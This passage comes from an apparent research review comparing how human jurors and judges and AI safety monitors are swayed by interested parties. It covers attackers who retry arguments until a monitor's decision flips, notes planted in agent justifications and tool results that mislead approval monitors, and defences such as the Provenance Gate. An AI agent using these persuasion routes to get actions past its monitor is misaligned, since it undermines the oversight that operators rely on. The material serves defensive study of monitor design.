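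If reasoning similarly protected a monitor from weak arguments but made it more vulnerable to strong ones, a test that mixed the two could produce a *D* close to zero, wrongly suggesting that reasoning made no difference.

The "strong" arguments in this experiment were convincing but not necessarily true. The researchers chose ones that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in other students. One was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, which the listeners had no way to check. Careful thought could therefore give an invented statistic more influence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* found a similar effect in Qwen3-32B, where thinking made the model discount bare claims but not those that came with a plausible method.

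Several experiments with other cues found the same pattern. In Chaiken (1980), people with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of how likable the speaker was. People without a stake were influenced by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues object that a long list of arguments can itself act as a cue, since listeners can notice its length without evaluating the arguments. The same objection applies to the consensus message in *Jagged Judges*, which contained three arguments while the other messages contained one. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* used visual prominence as the cue. Observers with a stake in the issue followed the arguments in a conversation regardless of which speaker was more prominent, while observers without a stake gave more superficial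 judgments.

The evidence is more mixed than these results suggest. The eight groups in the 1981 experiment had only about 18 students each, and the interaction between personal stake and source barely reached significance. Johnson and Eagly argue that research traditions have defined involvement differently. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls the results on whether a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking "somewhat unstable", and proposes that it does so only when people know little about the topic. Two experiments gave this some support. People who already know a lot may use the extra effort to defend what they believe.

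### When jurors struggle to follow the evidence

Jurors usually have a motive to think carefully, but they may not understand the evidence. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a civil trial. The plaintiff claimed that exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. The researchers varied the credentials of the plaintiff's scientific expert and whether he used technical terms or ordinary language, but kept his evidence otherwise the same. The defence expert always had impressive credentials and gave complex testimony.

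| Plaintiff's expert | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Complex testimony, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Simple testimony, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Simple testimony, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

As the theory predicts, impressive credentials helped when the testimony was complex. When it was simple, they didn't help and may even have hurt. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected technical language from an eminent scientist and reacted badly when they didn't hear it.

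The verdicts are much weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It reports *p* = .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but those groups had only 12 and 16 jurors. The percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 and 10 of 16, for which the same test gives *p* ≈ .18. The paper also reports *p* < .01 for the interaction between complexity and credentials, but the same recalculation gives about .04. The jurors' estimates of causation show a clearer interaction (*p* < .001).

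The experiment also doesn't establish why credentials mattered. Jurors answered about seven of ten factual questions correctly on average, and their scores were similar across the versions of the testimony. If complexity made them rely on credentials, it probably did so by making the evidence harder to evaluate rather than harder to remember.

In the experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, false answers also misled typed decision models more often when the arithmetic was hard. DeepSeek-R1 resisted invented authorities in mathematics but not in history, which fits this pattern. Ability seems to matter for both jurors and models, although a model can gain ability from training as well as from a reasoning trace.

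### The stories jurors construct

The way evidence is presented can still sway jurors who do work through it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors turn the evidence into a story that links events through causes and intentions. In their account, jurors then choose the verdict that best matches the story, relying on it rather than on the original evidence.

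The story plays much the same role as a monitor's reasoning trace *r*. But a juror who relied on the story alone could not correct a mistake in it by returning to the evidence. That juror's verdict would be closer to *P(y | r)* than to a monitor's *P(y | x, r)*.

To test whether stories influence verdicts, Pennington and Hastie had 130 students listen to a summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in the order the events had happened, which makes a story easier to construct, or in the order witnesses had given them at the trial.

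| Guilty verdicts | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Reordering the same 100 statements changed the conviction rate by up to 47 percentage points. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) still treats this result as central to the theory, and adds that lawyers are more likely to win a verdict if they preview the story behind it in their opening statement.

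Pennington and Hastie's earlier studies had shown only that jurors with different verdicts told different stories, so jurors might have chosen a verdict first and then constructed a story to justify it. Sceptics make the same objection to reasoning traces. Pennington and Hastie ran the new experiment partly to rule this out. They found that presentation affects the verdict, as their theory predicts, but chronological order could also make a case clearer or more forceful without the juror constructing a story. They also didn't vary how much the jurors thought, so a juror who gave an immediate verdict might have been just as sensitive to order.

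Story construction can also distort the rule a juror must apply. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe jurors who were told that a person must exhaust all means of avoiding combat before claiming self-defence. Many imagined what the defendant could have done differently, decided that he should never have been at the scene, and wrongly concluded that he had lost that right. The model that Zhao and colleagues asked about influenza pandemics made a similar mistake when it replaced the question with one that suited the persuader's answer.

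Jurors often skip parts of the rule as well. When Hastie gave 20 students a civil case and asked whether the defendant should pay punitive damages, only one fully considered every condition in the judge's instructions. A monitor that never checked whether the meal policy makes an exception for full restaurants would make the same kind of omission.

But a weak story can backfire. Hastie reports that mock jurors convicted more often when they heard a weak defence story than when they heard none. Adding a justification had a similar effect on Prompt Guard 2, but the classifier may just have learned an association, whereas a juror may reason that a defendant with a better story would have told it.

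Professional judges also seem to construct stories, but not in the same way as jurors. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges considering two of the cases they had given to mock jurors. The judges looked early for the facts that would decide between the likely verdicts, and spent more time on the credibility of witnesses than the jurors did. They also tended to compare the case with ones they had already decided. Four judges are far too few to show that expertise protects people from a persuasive story, and Hastie and Pennington expect judges to be susceptible too.

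### Judges who have to ignore what they know

Judges sometimes have to disregard information that they have already heard. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether they can by giving judges hypothetical cases with or without information that the law excludes. Five kinds of information influenced the judges' decisions:

- demands made during a settlement conference
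- conversations protected by attorney-client privilege
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions
- information the government had promised not to use at sentencing

The information affected the judges even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. They were better at disregarding statements obtained in violation of a defendant's right to counsel, and the outcome of a search when deciding whether there had been probable cause for it. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011) reports that 20.7% of judges who knew about a suppressed statement convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the judges ignored the statement completely.

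Mock jurors also have trouble disregarding evidence. A review quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* found that inadmissible evidence had a small but robust effect on verdicts even after an instruction to ignore it. For evidence favouring the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if it gave no reason, or if the reason was that the evidence had been obtained illegally. Judges may accept that reason more readily than jurors do. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges probably understand and respect rules that exclude evidence on policy grounds more than jurors do.

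These experiments are only partly about persuasion. A previous conviction is a fact, and it may be relevant even when the law excludes it, so a judge who gives it weight isn't necessarily reasoning badly. The judge has failed to follow a rule about which information counts. Instructions to monitors have also had mixed success, but the strict prompt that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini worked well enough to suggest that a model may sometimes be better than a judge at following an instruction to disregard information.

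### Intuitive judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, argue that judges mostly decide by intuition and only sometimes override it with deliberation. Judges' errors are therefore not evidence that deliberation fails. The researchers gave trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have an appealing wrong answer. According to ABA Journal's *Judges They're Just Like Us*, 15% of the judges got all three right and 31% got all three wrong. Distractions such as absurd settlement demands also influenced the judges' decisions in legal problems.

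Guthrie and colleagues accept that deliberation can lead to mistakes, but believe intuition misleads judges more often. They suggest remedies including more time, training, checklists and written opinions, which are the closest of the four to a reasoning monitor's trace. However, evidence that judges make intuitive errors doesn't show that writing an opinion would prevent them. Like the model traces discussed earlier, an opinion could justify a decision the judge had already made by intuition.

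*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) tested whether having to explain a judgment improves it. In two experiments, participants had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. This made them less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor the strategies they used, even in a task that required them to weigh several pieces of information. In contrast, reasoning pushed the scores of the models that Chegini and colleagues tested towards certainty, even when the scores were wrong. Neither experiment included persuasion, but the difference suggests that a person who has just explained a bad decision may be more willing to have it checked.

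### Expertise and the inclination to think

Expertise can help people recognise that an impressive detail is irrelevant. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to people without training and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts.

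Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) later confirmed the effect in four experiments with 385 college students, reported in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike, and students who did well on a test of analytical thinking were no less susceptible. To dismiss the neuroscience, a reader has to know what it does and doesn't explain, and can't get that knowledge just by being careful.

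In other settings, an inclination to think does seem to help people resist persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. People with a higher need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, resisted persuasion better, by 3.9 points per standard deviation. Expertise in the subject didn't predict resistance.

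This contradicts the neuroscience experiments less than it may seem to. Weisberg and colleagues tested neuroscientists, while Jones and colleagues asked participants to report their own expertise. The participants in their first two experiments were psychology undergraduates, few of whom can have been experts in physics or probability. The need-for-cognition result is also only a correlation, and people who enjoy thinking may differ in other ways. Resistance is also a mistake when the adviser is right.

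A more specific prediction of the two-route theory failed. Jones and colleagues expected that an adviser with a bad record would make people think harder for themselves, and so get better at telling true claims from false ones. In their first experiment, 123 students had four conversations with an adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and learned the correct answer after each one. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student. Students whose adviser had been wrong half the time or always were not reliably better at telling true claims from false ones, and on one measure, those whose adviser had always been wrong did significantly worse than those whose adviser had always been right.

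### Judging other people's arguments

Even people who produce poor arguments may be good at judging them. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argue that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and evaluating their arguments. On this account, people are lazy and biased when they argue for their own views but more demanding when someone else tries to convince them. If so, a human adjudicator judging an interested party's case would be using reasoning for the purpose it suits best.

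In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked participants to solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. Among those who didn't notice the argument was their own, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when its conclusion was wrong.

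The models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested were similarly lenient towards arguments they had supposedly written themselves. This suggests that if a reasoning monitor restates the employee's excuse in its trace, it may later treat the excuse as its own conclusion. The experiment doesn't test this, however, because the models wrote no trace.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people rated arguments as stronger when they agreed with the conclusion and spent more effort attacking those they disagreed with. This counts against the idea that people evaluate other people's arguments well, but not against the idea that they are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own.

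Jones and colleagues' study of AI advisers more directly challenges the idea that people are good at evaluating arguments, because its questions had correct answers. If people were good at this, the advisers should have had more trouble defending false answers. In the fifth conversation, they persuaded students 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% of the time for a true one, a difference that chance could easily explain. True answers had an advantage only when people were very confident in their own position at the start. The test was harder than most everyday arguments, because the fifth question was always one on which the student had little confidence and the adviser was a fluent language model. Adjudicators face similar conditions when they decide an unfamiliar case after hearing a practised advocate.

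### Where the comparison with monitors breaks down

Some results for models contradict the two-route theory. If a reasoning trace worked like careful thought, it should make a judge less sensitive to appeals that contain no argument. But step-by-step reasoning tended to make such appeals more effective in the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, and bare endorsements did the most harm to THEATER's reasoning models on preference tasks. The theory also classes both majority claims and emotional tone as cues, yet the 2026 LLM judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues resisted only the majority claims. The judges' training probably explains this difference better than how much they reasoned.

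A reasoning trace doesn't measure effort in the human sense. A student who expects the exam to start in ten years can save work by ignoring the arguments, while a single-pass classifier processes every word of a justification whether or not the outcome matters. Turning on a monitor's reasoning gives it more computation and lets it use intermediate results, which is closer to giving a juror a notepad than to giving a student a stake in the outcome. A human who takes the peripheral route and a model that writes no reasoning can therefore fail in the same way for different reasons.

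Unlike most jurors, monitors also learn from labelled examples, often many thousands, so a trained classifier may reject a familiar excuse without deliberating. A juror may hear only one case in a lifetime and has to rely on general rules, such as trusting an eminent scientist. Quick human judgment is therefore a poor guide to what a trained classifier can do.

Even experienced human judges get little reliable feedback. Guthrie and colleagues note that litigants seldom appeal and that appeals seldom lead to reversal, so a judge may never learn that a decision was wrong. With feedback, the people Jones and colleagues studied followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without it, they followed helpful advisers 38% of the time and consistently wrong ones 48% of the time. A better human comparison for a trained guard model would be someone who had ruled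 on thousands of similar requests and learned the correct answer each time, but none of the jurors or judges in these experiments had done that.

An attacker with repeated access to a monitor can also try many arguments on the same item and keep the one that works, as Wang, Chi and Jiang did with Jev. The monitor starts afresh with each request, but a juror would remember the earlier arguments. Experiments on people measure how a typical argument affects an average listener, so they are weak evidence of how a monitor would respond to an argument chosen because it had already worked on that monitor.

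## When hearing an interested party improves a verdict

A monitor that ignored every interested party would be impossible to persuade, but it would miss facts that should change its verdict, such as the manager's approval of the dinner. Listening to interested parties improves a monitor's verdicts only if the errors it prevents are more serious than the errors it causes.

In an invented example, a monitor that hears no explanations blocks 1,000 actions, 300 of which the user had authorised. If the monitor hears the agent's explanations, it releases 240 of those 300, but also 70 of the 700 unauthorised ones. Hearing explanations is then better overall as long as wrongly releasing an action does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one (240 ÷ 70). The benefit therefore depends largely on how much more often true explanations succeed than false ones, and economists have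 worked out some of the conditions under which they do.

### Claims nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

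For example, suppose only the employee knows how much of a $100 dinner was for business, and every amount is equally likely. The company wants to pay exactly that amount. The employee wants $10 more, and dislikes getting too much as much as getting too little by the same amount. If the employee reports only whether the business amount is below or above $30, the company pays the average for that range, which is $15 or $65. An employee whose true amount is $30 would like $40, exactly halfway between the two payments. Everyone below $30 therefore prefers the lower payment and everyone above it the higher one, so the company can believe both reports. It couldn't believe a more precise report, because employees would exaggerate. If the employee wants *b* dollars extra, the cutoff is 50 − 2*b* dollars, so once *b* reaches 25 the company can't believe any report.

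An employee who wants approval whatever the facts are has no reason to be even this honest. If one note made approval more likely, every employee would write it. The note would then be equally common on valid and invalid claims, and the checker would learn nothing from it. More generally, *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, shows that when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, talking leaves both as well off as meaningless messages would. It also shows that there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if their interests coincide.

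Real employees don't all lie whenever it would help them, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes lying with no downside for the liar as one extreme in a range. Suppose managers approve 20% of expensive dinners, everyone with approval says so in a note, and half of the others falsely claim to have it. Then only a third of the notes are true. If just a tenth of the others lie, 71% are true, and a checker with only the note to go on would usually be right to believe it. But it would then approve every false claim too. A monitor exists partly to stop people who are willing to lie, so a kind of claim that is reliable on average may be no help against them.

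### Evidence that people can hide but not forge

The result is different when the interested party can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose the employee has records showing that 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the dinner was for business, each equally likely, and the checker pays whatever share it expects. If the checker assumes the average of 50% when it sees no records, employees with 75 or 100% will produce theirs. The average among those who stay silent is then 25%, so employees with 50% do better by producing their records too. That lowers the average to 12.5%, so employees with 25% also produce theirs. Only employees with 0% stay silent, and a checker that understands this will assume 0% when it sees no records.

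In this example, the checker learns everything from one interested party. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition isn't generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

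Inferring guilt from silence is only as reliable as the assumption that the employee has the records. An honest employee whose manager approved the dinner in person has no email to produce, so the checker would treat them like a cheat. A coding agent can be in the same position if the user gave permission somewhere the monitor can't see.

Claude Code's auto mode withholds both the agent's prose and tool results from its monitor. It has a better reason to withhold the prose, because the monitor can't check the agent's assertions. Tool results are more like records, since the agent usually can't alter them. For example, a list of the user's jobs could show that the agent had cancelled the right one. But tool results can also contain injected arguments.

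### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

Even an advocate who never lies or hides anything can influence a perfectly rational judge by choosing what to investigate. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the outcome fully and honestly.

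With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With an investigation that settled every case, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. For 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to guilt | 30 | 30 |
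| Evidence points to innocence | 0 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives the probability of guilt as

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

At 50% the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

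Listening to the prosecutor doesn't change how often the judge is right. She would be right in 70 cases if she acquitted everyone, and she is right in 30 + 40 = 70 with the prosecutor's evidence. The evidence doesn't make her less accurate, because she knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation and interprets the result accordingly.

She would do much better if she could commit in advance to convicting only when guilt was at least 90% likely. An investigation that incriminated 30 innocent people would then produce no convictions, so the prosecutor would have to choose one that incriminated at most three. The judge would convict 33 defendants and be right in 97 cases. A monitor's operator can make this kind of commitment by fixing a threshold before any request arrives. However, a strict threshold does no harm here only because the prosecutor can always find better evidence, and a monitor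 will wrongly block honest people who can't.

A listener who forgets that somebody selected the evidence can be worse off than one who hears nothing. Suppose the judge took every incriminating report as reliable, however the prosecutor had obtained it. The prosecutor could then choose an investigation that incriminated everyone, and the judge would convict all 100 defendants, including the 70 who were innocent. If the judge had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, she would have been wrong only about the 30 who were guilty.

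Selection is just as misleading when each piece of evidence is sound by itself. Suppose the employee asks ten colleagues whether the claim is reasonable and submits one favourable reply. Each colleague independently endorses a valid claim 80% of the time and an invalid one 20% of the time. If the checker initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being valid and assumes the employee asked only one colleague, it will raise its estimate to 80% after seeing the reply. But an employee who asks ten colleagues will get at least one favourable reply for 89% of invalid claims and practically all valid ones, so the checker should raise its estimate only to about 53%.

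Attackers who keep whichever argument works, as Wang, Chi and Jiang did, select in the same way, and the monitor can't adjust for the arguments that failed.

### Interviews, rules and broken legs

Listening can also do harm when the speaker isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), 76 students predicted other students' grade averages for a semester. Each participant interviewed one student for 20 minutes, then learned that student's previous average and that it was the best statistical predictor. Most also made a prediction for a second student from background information alone.

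Predictions made without an interview correlated with actual grades at 0.61, and those made after one at only 0.31. Participants would have reached 0.65 by repeating the previous average. Dana and colleagues attribute the harm to dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to rely less on good information.

Some of the interviewees secretly switched to answering at random halfway through, following a rule based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. The interviewers rated the value of the information from these interviews at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 when the answers to the same kind of questions were truthful. The interviewers seem to have built a coherent story from whatever they heard, as Pennington and Hastie's jurors did with trial evidence.

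The result is less secure than the two correlations suggest, because participants were predicting only seven different grade averages. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews of eight other students, and the interviews made no difference (the correlation was 0.28 with them and 0.26 without). Previous grades were also a much weaker guide for that group, so there was less good information to dilute. When Dana and colleagues combined the experiments, interviews still significantly reduced accuracy. People expect interviews to help. In a third study, 57% of 169 students thought that even an interview with random answers would lead to better predictions than no interview.

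Broader research on expert judgment also favours fixed rules. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of statistical formulas and similar procedures. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but they were substantially better in only 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formulas almost always did as well as experts or better.

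The best-known objection is that a person may know a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. A formula that predicts from past habits whether someone will go to the cinema this week will be wrong if they have just broken a leg. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who coined the term "broken legs" for such facts, replied that if people were good at spotting them, they would be more accurate than formulas overall. Dana and colleagues point out that this reply treats all errors as equally important. An interviewer who makes several extra minor errors but catches one disastrous candidate may be worth having. But they doubt that interviewers can tell real broken legs from false alarms.

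It is also unclear how far the general finding applies to any one field. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* notes that many earlier reviews are hard to apply to medical practice because they pooled results from finance, medicine, psychology and education.

A trained classifier is like such a formula, and the manager's email is like the broken leg. The company can anticipate this kind of exception and give the checker a field for approvals, so that it doesn't have to interpret a free-form note. Listening to explanations is most valuable for exceptions that nobody anticipated, but the checker also has the least to compare those explanations with.

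### Two advocates before a biased judge

In the adversary system, each side selects evidence in its own favour, and the judge or jury hears both. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested whether this offsets a judge's prior bias. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, students acting as judges heard 50 short factual statements about a man who had used force when attacked in a tavern. Half the statements suggested lawful self-defence and half suggested the opposite. In the adversary version, a prosecutor and a defender each presented 25 statements; in the other, one person presented all 50. The researchers had biased half of the students towards a guilty verdict by first reading them a series of similar cases in which the action was mostly unlawful.

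Unbiased students reached similar verdicts in both versions, but biased students chose guilty significantly more often when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when students in the one-presenter version had heard only the statements against the defendant.

Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, suggest that people discount what an openly partisan presenter tells them but are less critical of one who seems balanced. If so, the adversary format worked partly by reminding students that somebody had selected the evidence. A monitor may likewise need text from an interested party to be identified before it can discount that text properly.

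Damaska raises several objections to the experiment. The researchers had no independent measure of the right verdict, so the biased students who resisted their bias may have been the ones who reached the wrong verdict. The students also heard the statements as established facts and didn't have to decide whether to believe a witness. In continental European courts, the judge questions witnesses directly, but the students listened passively in both versions. The experiment was therefore more a comparison of two ways of summing up a case than of two legal systems. It also used perfectly balanced evidence, which leaves an unusual amount of room for a prior bias to decide the outcome.

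In a follow-up study, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), students played lawyers who could buy facts about a case. Diamond and Zeisel report that students rewarded for winning bought more facts than those rewarded for helping the judge, but only when most of the facts were against their client. The students rewarded for winning also gave a more slanted account of the facts, though less so when their opponent was rewarded for winning too. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers, who have many cases, would put the same extra effort into a losing one.

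Hearing both sides may still leave gaps. Damaska notes that neither party will bring up a fact that both prefer to hide. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret the evidence and what they believe about their own case, so a judge can't rely on an advocate's sincerity either. Most safety monitors are even further from a fair hearing, because they receive arguments from the party that wants approval and none for refusal.

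### Language models hearing two advocates

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested language models as judges in 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the real judges. Four models wrote a total of 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Each of 20 judge set-ups read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, written by different models, and had to choose a winner.

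If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m₁* and *m₂* of the cases, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

*p₂* = |*m₁* − *m₂*| / 2*n*.

Advocates argue either side at random, so a judge that ignored them should let each win about half the time. *p₂* would then be near 0, and it reaches 0.5 if one advocate always wins. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58 and 70% of cases, depending on the judge. Some of this is luck, because with about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would still give the more successful advocate about 54% on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the stronger won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

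Two other tests help explain these scores. In one, the judge first decided a case without arguments, then read one argument for the opposite verdict, either as a fresh case or as a reply to its own decision. In the other, the researchers swapped the order of the two sides.

| Judge | Cases won by the more successful advocate | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, fresh case | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, as a reply | Verdict changed by swapping the order |
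|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60.3% | 11% | 55% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 17% | 11% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 68.5% | 76% | 59% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 69.5% | 93% | 69% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 82% | 77% | 57.8% |

GPT-5-nano looks the least persuadable in the first column, but one-sided arguments changed most of its verdicts. Swapping the order of the two sides' arguments changed more of them than tossing a coin would have. It seems to have been unable to tell the stronger argument from the weaker, so the two sides' arguments roughly cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 have similar scores in the first column, apparently for a better reason, since they usually kept their own verdict on a case when given an argument against it. Hearing both sides can therefore hide a judge's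 weakness as well as protect against it.

The format also affected Sonnet's results. The same kind of argument changed five times as many verdicts when it came as a reply to Sonnet's own decision as when two parties disagreed. The paper attributes this to models' tendency to agree with users, which has less effect when there is no single user to please.

More reasoning made little consistent difference to how often one-sided arguments changed a judge's verdict. The set-up with more reasoning changed its verdict less often in 19 of 30 comparisons, but those comparisons reuse the same ten pairs of set-ups, so they are not independent. Every judge was also prompted to think step by step, so the study did not include a single-pass classifier.

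Legal content influenced the verdicts, but apparently only slightly. In all eight comparisons, an advocate that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often than it lost against the same model without the summary. The informed advocate won an average of 61% of cases with GPT-4o and 54% with GPT-5.1, which may have needed less help. Judges also tended to be more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones. The paper takes this as tentative evidence that content matters, because models probably know more American law and can better recognise good arguments about it.

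Some judges also responded to the number of arguments. Qwen models sided with the advocate who made more points in 55 to 59% of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 43 to 45%. These are correlations, and an advocate with a weak case may argue differently from one with a strong case.

The study can't show whether hearing the advocates improved the verdicts, because the cases had no agreed answer. It also doesn't compare the models with human judges. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than expected by chance. Like the model judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. The models may have been responding to something the graduates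 didn't value, but the graduates agreed so little with each other that it is hard to say whether the models or either graduate judged the arguments better.

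## Ways to make a monitor harder to persuade and what they cost

An operator can keep an outsider's arguments away from a monitor or help the monitor resist them. Keeping the arguments away protects more reliably against persuasion, but the monitor also misses anything true in them.

### Deciding without the outsider's text

Wang and colleagues, who argued Jev out of about a third of its correct decisions, also built a defence called the Provenance Gate. It relies on the application to label each piece of text by source. In the expense example, the claim form is the record *s₀*, the manager's email is an authorised entry *A*, and the employee's note and the restaurant's paragraph are unauthorised entries *U*. The gate works as follows:

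1. The application gets the model's verdict on *s₀* alone, and later on *s₀*, *A* and *U* together, as it would without the gate.
2. The gate removes *U* and asks the model again. The verdict on *s₀* and *A* is the trusted verdict.
3. In the same query, the gate asks whether any authorised entry changes the rule and not just the facts. If *A* changed the verdict and the model isn't at least 50% sure that the rule is unchanged, the case goes to a person. So does any case where the trusted answer lies exactly on the boundary between two verdicts.
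4. Otherwise the gate returns the trusted verdict. If the verdict with *U* was different, it also reports an attempted manipulation.

The gate's output therefore depends only on the model's answers to two inputs, *s₀* alone and *s₀* with *A*. Neither input contains *U*, so no wording of *U* can change the output, even if the outsider knows how the gate works. This holds as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the application labels every source correctly. An outsider who can insert unlabelled text into the record can bypass the gate.

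The gate adds at most one extra query. It adds none if there are no authorised entries, because the trusted verdict is the one the model gave at the start. Asking again only when the verdict had changed would take fewer queries, but an outsider's comment could then cancel out the manager's email and leave the original rejection in place.

When the researchers replayed their 75 successful attacks on Jev, the gate stopped all 75, while four prompt-based defences stopped 41 to 57%. The gate was bound to stop them all, because each attack started from a correct decision and included no authorised entries, so the gate restored that decision. A more informative test used 18 synthetic records in which an authorised source changed a fact. With Jev, the gate let all the changes through, but with kev-0.8B, a much smaller typed model, it wrongly held back 45.5%.

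The gate's main drawback is that the monitor loses true information from outsiders. Jev got 80 of the 300 test questions wrong before anyone commented, and the gate would leave such errors in place even if a commenter pointed them out. Wang and colleagues suggest sending useful comments to an authorised reviewer, which takes a person's time. The gate also can't help a guard model when a chatbot user writes the request and the excuse as one text.

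The gate's design assumes that any monitor can be persuaded, whether or not it reasons, so the design doesn't depend on any of the three views. It fits best with the view that reasoning changes little and what a monitor reads matters more.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured the effect of hiding an agent's justification for a payment from the monitor. The study built twelve monitors by pairing each of four small open models with each of three records to check payments against: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal. All twelve also read the agent's justification. Notes planted in the justification almost never got a fraud approved, but many made monitors block correct payments. When Zanolini hid the justification, wrongful blocking fell to within five percentage points of its normal rate. Many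 of the notes were commands or false notices, so the result is only partly about arguments.

Zanolini also raised the reasoning effort of three frontier models from the lowest setting to the highest, and none of each model's 900 verdicts changed. But the planted notes hadn't misled these models at the lowest setting. The models' remaining errors came from forged records, which a monitor can't detect through more reasoning if it has no other records to compare them with.

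### Arguing for both verdicts

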